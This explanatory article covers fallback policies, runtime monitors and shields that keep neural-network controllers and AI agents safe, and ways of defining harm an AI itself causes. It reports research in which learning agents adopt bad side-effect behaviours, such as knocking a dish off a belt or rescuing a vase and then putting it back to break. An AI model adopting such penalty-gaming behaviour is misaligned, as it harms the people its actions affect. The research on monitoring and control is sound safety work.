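# Safe Fallback Policies for AI Systems That Are Themselves the Main Source of Potential Harm

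## What a fallback policy is and how control passes to it

A fallback policy is the rule that takes control of a machine or program when its operators can no longer trust its usual way of choosing actions. For example, an airliner may revert to a simpler set of control laws, and a delivery robot may brake to a halt when its navigation software steers it at a wall. Engineers have built fallbacks for decades, but they have become more important because the software that chooses the actions is now often a neural network. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, and engineers can seldom prove what it will do in every situation.

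The arrangement is much the same across fields. A task policy, the capable but unverified controller, proposes an action. A monitor checks the proposal, the condition of the machine, or both. If the check succeeds, the action goes through unchanged; otherwise, control passes to the fallback policy. The condition that sets off the switch is called the trigger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, lists some of the names that different fields gave the fallback as they reinvented it: recovery controller, reversionary controller, safety controller, verified controller. The task policy need not be software; in some of the tutorial's examples it is a human pilot.

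### A car and a wall

A system's state is the information needed to predict what happens next. For a car driving straight at a wall, it is the distance to the wall and the car's speed. An action is something the controller can do at a given moment, such as accelerating or braking. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The safety specification defines which states must never occur, in this case any in which the car touches the wall.

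A system can satisfy its specification now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A car that moves at speed *v* and can slow down at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that take off 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres. The recoverable states are those from which the fallback policy can still prevent the harm. If the fallback policy is "brake as hard as possible", these are the states in which the car is at least its stopping distance from the wall.

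Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and finds the car 10.5 metres from the wall at that speed. The state is recoverable, with half a metre to spare. The task policy proposes to hold the speed, but by the next check the car would be 9.5 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time. The monitor therefore has to evaluate the state the proposed action would lead to as well as the current one. It rejects the proposal, the brakes come on, and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

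With brakes half as strong, the same car needs 20 metres. Hobbs and colleagues stress that whether a state is safe therefore depends on which controller will take over from there, and a better fallback leaves the task policy more room to work in. For most machines, no simple formula gives the boundary of the safe states. Engineers then either compute a cautious estimate of the recoverable region beforehand or have the monitor repeatedly simulate the fallback from the current state to check that it still ends somewhere safe. An estimate that is too generous is dangerous, while one that is too cautious makes the monitor interrupt the task policy unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce these unnecessary interruptions by giving a wheeled robot several fallback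 controllers and working out the region that fits its current circumstances. Their monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average.

### Why designers split the system

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why testing the task policy is not an adequate alternative to a fallback where the stakes are high. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Regulators expect an airliner to suffer a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel. Makers of conventional flight software reach such figures by combining a feasible amount of testing with a near-complete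 understanding of the design, which is missing for neural networks.

Splitting the system makes it possible to guarantee a correct result by verifying only part of it. The computer scientist Lui Sha illustrates this with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). The program has a slow sorting routine that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast routine can rearrange the list only through a small verified component that prevents it from altering, adding or deleting items. When it finishes, a single pass through the list checks whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast routine does, though a bad one can delay it.

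Commands to physical machines are harder to check, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a steering command is correct. Sha's method instead tests whether the simple controller could still stabilise the machine after the command. It rejects any command that might make that impossible and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct.

The fallback does not have to be able to do the task, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference from the task policy as fundamental. A delivery car's fallback, for example, may only be able to brake. A simple fallback also keeps the proof small. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the task policy grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the task policy, which helps when that policy is a network under frequent retraining.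 A second copy of the network would be a poor fallback because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, copies share their design faults. Even two networks that different teams trained on different data may fail on the same hard case, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that their failures are independent.

Sha says this arrangement works only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. Bloomfield and Rushby are more worried about what information the monitor has. An unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a block of airspace is an easy case, because an ordinary navigation system can determine whether it is inside. A monitor for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, and the software that finds them is usually a neural network too. In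 the fatal Uber collision in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never worked out the victim's path. Even a perfect check would have found nothing wrong if it relied on that software's output. Designers can give the monitor simpler perception that they can verify, which leads to crude and sometimes needless interventions, or richer perception that they cannot verify. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather layer the two, with a simple verified backup underneath.

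### From fail-safe machines to runtime assurance

Fail-safe design is much older than software. On a train with air brakes, pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, so a split pipe applies them. Many nuclear reactors have control rods that hang from electromagnets and drop into the core when the power fails. Neither response depends on a monitor. The designer has chosen a resting state that does little or no harm and arranged for the machine to fall into it. The right state depends on which danger the designer is guarding against. For example, a door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape a fire but can also let burglars in.

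The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brought the idea to control software. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change a controller safely while the machine is running. Sha summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the whole keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for decades. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the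 conditions in which the secondary controller could fly it.

Engineers now use the term runtime assurance for methods that check a controller's commands during operation and override the unsafe ones. Simplex, which uses a hard switch, is one such method. Others adjust the proposed command only as much as safety requires, or blend the commands of the two controllers in changing proportions. A similar method in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is the shield, which blocks or replaces single actions. Jäger and colleagues prefer the hard switch for small onboard computers because adjustment can make the commands fluctuate rapidly near the boundary, and blended control is difficult to prove safe.

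In the best-known success of runtime assurance, the task policy was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system continually projects the path this manoeuvre would take and acts when that path, with a margin, meets the terrain. Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report a concern that helps explain this order: one pilot thought a single false pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off.

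Designs also differ in what happens after the switch. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which get the machine out of danger and return control as soon as they can, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task in a simpler way. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently. The paper adapts that design to neural controllers and does not make the switch permanent.

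### Machines that may stop and machines that must carry on

Machines fall into two classes according to whether their fallback can end in a stop. A fail-safe system can stop when a fault develops. A faulty train, for example, comes to a halt, which delays its passengers, and the operator takes it out of service. A fail-operational system has to keep working through the fault because stopping would cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and aircraft capable of vertical landing can come to rest somewhere safe, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and a spacecraft has to settle into a safe orbit. The 777's secondary controller is fail-operational because it keeps flying the aeroplane.

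Some systems are hard to classify. A nuclear plant can shut down, but doing so is disruptive and expensive, and it can be a complex operation that needs expert staff. Operators therefore usually put an intermediate system between normal control and shutdown to keep the plant running within safe limits. Self-driving cars are hard to classify too. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that emergency braking is enough as the only fallback, because forward collisions are just one of many kinds of accident. A US study sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories.

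### Two machines with neural controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the same Simplex design into one machine of each class. They treat every neural network as untrustworthy by definition. A single circuit board runs two virtual machines, which act as separate computers, and a thin layer of software beneath them, called a hypervisor, controls which processors, memory and devices each may use. One virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network. The other reads the safety-relevant sensors, drives the motors, and runs the monitor and the fallback. The network receives sensor readings and sends back its proposed command through a narrow channel, so neither the network nor an intruder who breaks into its virtual machine can control the motors directly.

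The first machine is a pendulum that stands upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The monitor computes an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and arm. The index is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple conventional controller should be able to recover. When the index reaches 1, that controller takes over from the network. The network gets control back only when the index has dropped below 0.1, which keeps the two from alternating rapidly. The monitor runs every two milliseconds and also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. When the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback controller restored its balance, and the network resumed control.

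This monitor checks the present state instead of the state that the next command will produce, which is the mistake the car's monitor had to avoid. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They left the prediction out because computing time on the board was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and in extensive experiments the omission never mattered. Those experiments are good evidence that the monitor keeps this pendulum safe, but its safety is no longer proven. Timing was also tight, since the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network took 3.98 milliseconds in a 4-millisecond control cycle.

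The second machine is a small rover that drives down a corridor. Its monitor uses distances from a laser scanner, ahead and to both sides, and leaves the camera to the network because the experimenters considered laser ranging easier to certify. As an obstacle gets nearer, the fallback caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and in the innermost zone stops the rover until a human operator acknowledges the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop command followed within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, the experimenters doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the caps slowed it in the bends and it reached the end without a collision or a stop. The side zones deserve less confidence than the front ones because the experimenters had shrunk them to avoid false stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. They had assumed that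 the network never asks for more than 1 metre per second, which was no longer true under the attack.

The same architecture uses very different fallbacks for the pendulum and the rover. Gravity pulls the pole down whatever the controller does, so the pendulum's fallback has to keep controlling it well. The rover endangers the corridor only by moving, so its last resort is to stand still. Software agents are more like the rover. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the check-before-acting pattern to AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing infrastructure, with a gate that examines each change before it takes effect. There is no equation of motion to determine which states are recoverable, and the assurance is only probabilistic, but if the gate refuses a change, the infrastructure stays as it was. That is reassuring if the agent was the danger, but much less so if the agent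 was trying to repair infrastructure that was already failing. Does the right fallback depend on whether the danger comes from outside or from the AI itself, and if so, when is stopping enough?

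## Telling harm the AI causes from harm it fails to prevent

Whether stopping is enough depends on which harms the designers want to rule out. They may want to keep everyone near the AI safe, whatever the source of the danger, or only to make sure that the AI does not make anyone worse off. An external hazard is a danger that would be present even if the AI did nothing, such as a storm that threatens a power grid. AI-caused harm is harm that would not have happened had the AI done nothing, and most of the difficulty lies in defining what counts as doing nothing.

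### A bound on harm from the AI itself

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, runs a programme that set out to put powerful AI under mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, laid out the original plan. As in the Simplex architecture, a "backup" policy would take over when the high-performance policy failed its safety check. Dalrymple wanted the safety specifications to concentrate on "harm that might be caused from within the system itself", and gave an example, which in slightly simplified notation is:

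Pr [ for some person *v*: Harmed(*v*, World(AIController, *ω*)) and not Harmed(*v*, World(DoNothing, *ω*)) ] < 10⁻⁴

*ω* stands for one complete way everything unknown could turn out, including the weather, sensor noise and what other people do. World(AIController, *ω*) is the course of events that a mathematical model of the surroundings predicts when the AI is in control and the unknowns turn out as *ω*. World(DoNothing, *ω*) is the course of events when a controller that does nothing replaces the AI and the unknowns turn out the same way. Harmed is a test of whether a given person comes to harm in a given course of events, and the designers have to define it. The whole expression therefore limits the chance that at least one person comes to harm who would have been fine without the AI's actions. The limit in the example is one in ten thousand.

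The formula is about what happens to people, so a specification that mentions only the AI's inputs and outputs could not express it. The formula needs a model of the world. Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit that model, because every guarantee depends on it.

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work that included the backup policy and moved its £18 million to software tools for proofs, because AI progress outran the original plan. *Safeguarded AI* still gives a limit on harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual" as an example of a specification, and some of the programme's applications may combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

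### Scoring the same events in two ways

A specification that counts every harm drops the second half of the formula:

Pr [ for some person *v*: Harmed(*v*, World(AIController, *ω*)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Suppose an AI manages a power grid, and the coming year could go in a million equally likely ways. In 300 of them, a storm causes a blackout that injures someone if the AI does nothing. The AI prevents 200 of those blackouts, but in 50 other cases its own switching injures someone who would have been fine. Someone is therefore injured in 150 cases. The specification that counts every harm allows 100, so the AI fails it. It passes Dalrymple's, which counts only the 50 cases the AI caused.

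A controller that does nothing fails the first test even more badly, with 300 cases, but passes Dalrymple's test with a score of exactly zero, since the two worlds in the formula are then the same. A fallback that has to meet a limit on all harm must therefore be good at managing storms. If the limit covers only AI-caused harm, a system that has never acted can meet it by remaining inactive. It is harder to say whether a system that stops halfway through a task would also meet it.

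Any controller that passes the stricter test also passes Dalrymple's, because every AI-caused harm is also a harm. But a controller can pass Dalrymple's test and fail the stricter one. For example, an AI that could prevent all 300 blackouts at no risk but prevents none of them would get a perfect score on Dalrymple's test.

Dalrymple's formula also tracks individuals. Suppose the AI cuts power to one district to save another, and so injures one resident while sparing ten elsewhere. Fewer people are injured, but the case still counts as AI-caused harm because that one resident would otherwise have been safe. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example that shows why someone might want to track individuals. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another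 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, but the first kills nobody, while one in ten of all patients given the second is killed by it and would have lived untreated.

Richens and colleagues turn this into a measure. They define harm as how much worse the patient's actual outcome is than the outcome under a chosen default action, such as no treatment, or zero if it is no worse. Averaging this over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm. Expected benefit is calculated the same way from how much better the actual outcome is, and benefit minus harm equals the difference in average outcome between the treatment and the default. The cautious treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the risky one has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both improve the average outcome by 0.3, so an agent that gives harm extra weight will choose the cautious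 one.

Nobody can directly observe both what happens when an AI acts and what would have happened otherwise. A trial cannot treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same time, and a grid operator cannot run the same storm twice. Evaluators can use test data to measure how often people are harmed, but separating the harm the AI caused from harm with external causes depends on the model's prediction of what would have happened otherwise.

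### Three meanings of doing nothing

A baseline is the course of events with which designers compare the AI's effects. Researchers on side effects have studied the choice of baseline closely because they want to train agents to avoid needless damage without listing every kind. They usually subtract from the agent's reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that a badly chosen baseline can teach an agent bad behaviour. The paper tests this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and scores each agent from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best.

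The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It gives the agent a reason to interfere by preventing changes that the agent would not have caused. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8, usually leaving the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues favour, it scored 0. It had learned to knock the dish off the belt because the person eating it would have permanently changed the world.

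The initial inaction baseline, which Dalrymple's formula uses, is the world as it would now be if the AI had never acted. It solves the sushi problem, because the person would have eaten the dish anyway. But it can lead to offsetting, where an agent undoes its own good effects to return the world to the baseline. In the vase test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back, because the vase was broken in the baseline world and an intact one counted as a deviation. Agents did not offset when the penalty ignored reversible changes, because they were then not penalized for rescuing the vase.

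Dalrymple's formula gives no incentive to offset, since it penalises only harm, not every difference from the baseline. However, it doesn't forbid offsetting. If an AI pulls someone out of a river and then throws them back, the person drowns both in the actual world and in the baseline, so the formula counts no harm caused by the AI.

People sometimes want an AI to offset its own effects. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. They worry more about an AI that reverses something it did long ago, because people may have since made plans that rely on the change.

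The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. All the agents with this baseline did well on both the sushi and vase tests. However, the baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent gets no penalty.

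Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts. After each action, the program simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both from the actual state and from the state it would be in had it skipped that action. Any difference between the two futures, such as a broken vase, is counted against that action. Turner and colleagues looked at a single future moment, which misses anything that happens later, so Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

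One problem remains even with rollouts. If the baseline is that the AI skips an action and then does nothing, a car it is driving on a winding road would crash, so almost any damage the AI does looks minor by comparison. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent spills coffee in the car and gets no penalty, because the car would have crashed in the baseline anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that works across tasks.

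The table shows whether three events count against a robot under each baseline.

| Event | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves a dish alone and a person eats it | Yes | No | No |
| The robot rescues a doomed vase, then puts it back and it breaks | Yes | No | Yes |
| The robot puts a safe vase on the belt, then stops, and the vase breaks | Yes | Yes | Yes, for putting it there |

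### An AI that created the hazard it now holds back

The last row of the table is a simple version of a case that matters for fallbacks. Suppose an AI in a chemical plant speeds up a reaction and then has to keep adjusting the cooling to stop the vessel from overheating. The monitor then stops the AI, and the vessel overheats and bursts. Did the AI cause that harm?

Initial inaction gives the natural answer: the AI caused the harm, because the reaction would have run at its old speed if the AI had never acted. If the designer applies stepwise inaction to the stop alone, however, the stop looks harmless in every state of every system, because the baseline is doing nothing at that step, which is the same as stopping. Stepwise inaction is useful for evaluating the actions that come before a stop, but it cannot show that the stop is safe.

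Rollouts attribute the harm to the action that sped up the reaction, because the vessel bursts if the AI does nothing afterward. A monitor whose fallback is inaction would run the same simulation before allowing an action, so it could have blocked the speed-up even if the AI intended to manage the cooling.

### An AI that replaced someone who would have acted

Now suppose that the AI took over the control room from a night operator, who has moved to another job. A pipe starts leaking from age. The AI does not notice, and the leak injures a worker. The operator would have closed the valve.

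Whether the AI caused the injury depends on what "the AI does nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In that case nobody is in the control room and the leak injures the worker anyway, so the AI has not caused the injury. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed ways to limit an AI's impact in 2017, instead imagined that nobody ever switched the AI on. In that case the operator still has the job and closes the valve, so the AI has caused the injury. Dalrymple's formula replaces the AI with a controller that does nothing, so under it the AI has not caused the injury unless whoever builds the world model puts the operator back in the control room.

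The better baseline here is a world in which nobody had deployed the AI, because deploying it removed the operator. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this kind of baseline, defining baseline value as the value, by the designer's own preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. In its model, the world follows separate rules of change in that case, and under those rules people keep improving things.

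In Marklund and colleagues' gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state that past human work has already produced, and 3.7 from improvements that people would make later. An AI that did no damage but brought human work to a halt would therefore score about 4.1, just over half the baseline. The numbers depend on settings that the researchers describe as quite arbitrary, but they illustrate how much value can be lost when a passive AI has displaced the people who were doing the work. A similar baseline, which the researchers credit to Vanessa Kosoy, is an agent that hands every decision to a human.

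### Two causes, each enough for the harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. One of two neighbouring camps holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with inaction finds no harm, and Dalrymple's formula gives the same result. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees. Cases like this are known as pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

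Beckers and colleagues deal with it by improving the test for causation. The ordinary test changes the event and checks whether the outcome changes too. Their version, which builds on earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, also lets the tester hold some other facts as they actually were. In fact the rebels killed nobody, because the bomb came first. So the tester removes the bombing, still assumes the rebels killed nobody, and finds the refugees alive, which means the bombing caused their deaths.

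Causation is only part of their definition. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- the person's actual outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing, which the modeller has to choose and defend;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

A stronger notion, strict harm, also requires that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. With survival as the default, the bombing strictly harms the refugees, because being killed by the rebels would have been no worse than being killed by the drone.

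Their self-driving car example shows why they need both notions. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert Bob, the driver, and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. With no injury as the default, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the maker can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he would have avoided both the fence and the other vehicle if the car had alerted him. If alerting him counts as an alternative and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition does not determine who is right, but it shows that the dispute is about which options the car should have had.

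The definition gives a less satisfying answer when two causes arrive at the same moment. Suppose an AI opens a circuit breaker just as lightning destroys the same power line. Either event alone would have caused the blackout. Without the AI's action, the blackout would still have happened, because the lightning did strike and there is no later cause to hold back. Only removing both events prevents the blackout, so the definition treats the pair as the cause and the AI's action as part of it. Read literally, this means the AI alone has not harmed anyone. To rule out such cases, designers would have to count every action that forms part of a cause of harm.

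### When failing to help counts as harm

Beckers and colleagues also accept that an omission can be a cause. This seems to threaten the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, because almost everyone fails to help almost everyone else almost all the time. They respond by measuring harm against a default level of wellbeing. In an example from the philosophical literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so simply comparing the two outcomes makes this a harm. Beckers and colleagues say that Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so his default is not having them, and Batman does not harm him by keeping them. But if Batman had bought him a set every season for years, Robin could reasonably expect another, and keeping them would harm him.

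On this view, whether an AI has caused harm depends on what people could reasonably expect of it, rather than on whether it acted. A warehouse robot that fails to put out a fire has harmed nobody, because nobody expected it to fight fires, but a fire-suppression system that fails to put one out has caused harm. If a fallback turns that system off, the resulting inaction is itself harmful.

People can disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors overall but misses one that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have done. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy and that the outcome should be compared with those this policy could have produced. The same disagreement would arise over the night operator. No formula settles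 it, but under the definition each side has to state its default.

Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level of wellbeing to the default action that Richens and colleagues use, because a default action can never count as harmful, whatever it is. Suppose the default is to follow the guidelines, and a doctor who follows them gives a patient a rare allergic reaction. By that definition the doctor has done no harm, even if the patient is now far worse off. In Dalrymple's formula, inaction can never count as harmful either. This is not a problem if people can do without the AI, but it is a serious gap if they depend on it. But a default action is much easier to simulate than a level of wellbeing that people are entitled to, and engineers need something they can simulate. The causal account also needs a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures an AI's causal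 harm against a baseline decision that led to a harmless outcome.

### Choosing the baseline before the AI acts

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a different objection, that comparing options patient by patient can produce circular rankings. Its invented example has three options for tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of the patients die within a year, and the rest keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than without treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better without treatment than on weak antibiotics.

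The circle arises because the comparison counts who does better but not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud would rather compare average outcomes, which trials can measure and which always give a consistent ranking. In their example, with outcomes scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. But averages don't distinguish between Richens and colleagues' two treatments, and a limit on AI-caused harm is meant to capture that difference.

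Dalrymple's formula avoids the circle because it compares every controller with the same baseline, so each gets a single number. The problem would return if engineers compared each new version of an AI only with the previous one. Each update could then look acceptable even if the latest version did more harm than the first, relative to having no AI. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the share of people who would do worse under the action with the better average outcome than under another available action. This is useful for choosing between two treatments, but it provides no fixed baseline for measuring the harm of deploying the AI.

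A single baseline also gives no sense of scale. As Marklund and colleagues note, a robot that knocks over a vase has fallen below the baseline value, and so has one that destroys a city. They add a much lower reference point, orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build structures out of blocks, it might be a world of randomly chosen blocks. If *V*₀ is the baseline value and *V*⊥ the orthogonal value, then a performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic when

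*V* ≤ *η* *V*⊥ + (1 − *η*) *V*₀

An *η* of 0 means the AI does no better than if nobody had deployed it, and an *η* of 1 means it has eliminated the baseline's entire advantage over an arbitrary world. In the gridworld, where the orthogonal value is zero, the AI that only halts human work is about 0.47-catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues considered several other reference points. Reinforcement learning usually compares an AI with the best possible performance, but an AI can fall short of that and still do a lot of good. The worst possible performance describes a malicious AI, while they are worried about one that does damage as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that acts at random would barely affect a Minecraft world but could wreck a more fragile one, so comparing an AI with it means different things in different environments. Other researchers measure an AI against a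 reference policy of their choice, but an AI can do worse than a very good policy without causing harm.

Whether an AI has caused harm can depend on the baseline, so it matters who chooses the baseline and when. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers software agents that can change systems such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. It defines an action as having a side effect if the action changes the likely state of one of these systems compared with a null action, and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse the change on its own. A contract fixes in advance which safe default applies in each situation, so an operator cannot wait to see what an action will cost and then pick the default that makes the action look least harmful.

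## Fallback policies against outside hazards in safe reinforcement learning

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually counts every harm, whatever caused it. The agent is usually a simulated car, robot or submarine, and the hazard is external, such as a wall, a cliff or a shrinking oxygen supply. An agent facing such a hazard often comes to harm even if it stops acting, so the fallback policy has to act early enough to prevent the harm.

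### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to build a shield for a learning agent. In one of their examples, the agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and has to learn to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible. Nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to experiment while the shield keeps it from flooding or emptying the tank.

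Engineers first write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch. A program turns these rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when they break a rule. The automaton keeps track of things the water level doesn't show, such as how long ago the valve last switched.

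The next step is to build an abstract model of the environment. In this model, water flows into the tank at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and it flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The model must allow for everything the real tank can do, but it can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater.

A program then combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. The tank's game has 602 positions. Each second the environment picks any water level that the model permits, and the agent picks a valve setting. The agent loses as soon as it breaks a rule. The program then finds the winning region, which is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program removes the losing positions, then every position from which the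 environment can force the game into a removed one, and repeats the second step until there are no more positions to remove.

The finished shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next. It can act before the agent, offering only the actions that pass, or after the agent, replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The tank's shield never opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nobody draws any water. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed long enough for 3 litres to drain. Leaving the valve alone would not be safe, because the tank could eventually overflow if the valve was open or run dry if it was closed.

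Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the specification, and that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. Both proofs depend on the model but not on how the agent learns. If water came in at 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the agent would count as having won the game, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

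Shields have been tested in several simulations. In one, a car learned to drive round a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the computer game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. Shielded agents can learn faster partly because they can learn from the blocked action as well as its replacement. However, an agent may go on proposing unsafe actions if the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

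### The recoverable set

Solving the game produces a fallback and the region where it works at the same time. But engineers often have a fallback already, such as emergency braking, and need to know from which states it will succeed. For a fallback policy *π* and a limit *ε* on the chance of harm, the recoverable set is

R(*π*, *ε*) = { states *s* : Pr[ harm | start in *s* and follow *π* ] ≤ *ε* }

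The monitor allows an action only if the next state is still in this set. If the result of the action is uncertain, the monitor can check the whole sequence instead, and allow action *a* in state *s* only if

Pr[ harm | take *a* in *s*, then follow *π* ] ≤ *ε*

Alshiekh and colleagues' winning region is the recoverable set of the best possible fallback when the environment does its worst and *ε* is zero.

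Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. Its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor runs once a second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The table shows what the monitor does with four proposals.

| Distance to wall | Proposed action | Distance one second later | Speed one second later | Distance needed to stop | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
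| 70 m | Hold speed | 50 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | Yes |
| 70 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 48.5 m | 23 m/s | 52.9 m | No |
| 50 m | Hold speed | 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | No |
| 50 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | 32.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | Yes |

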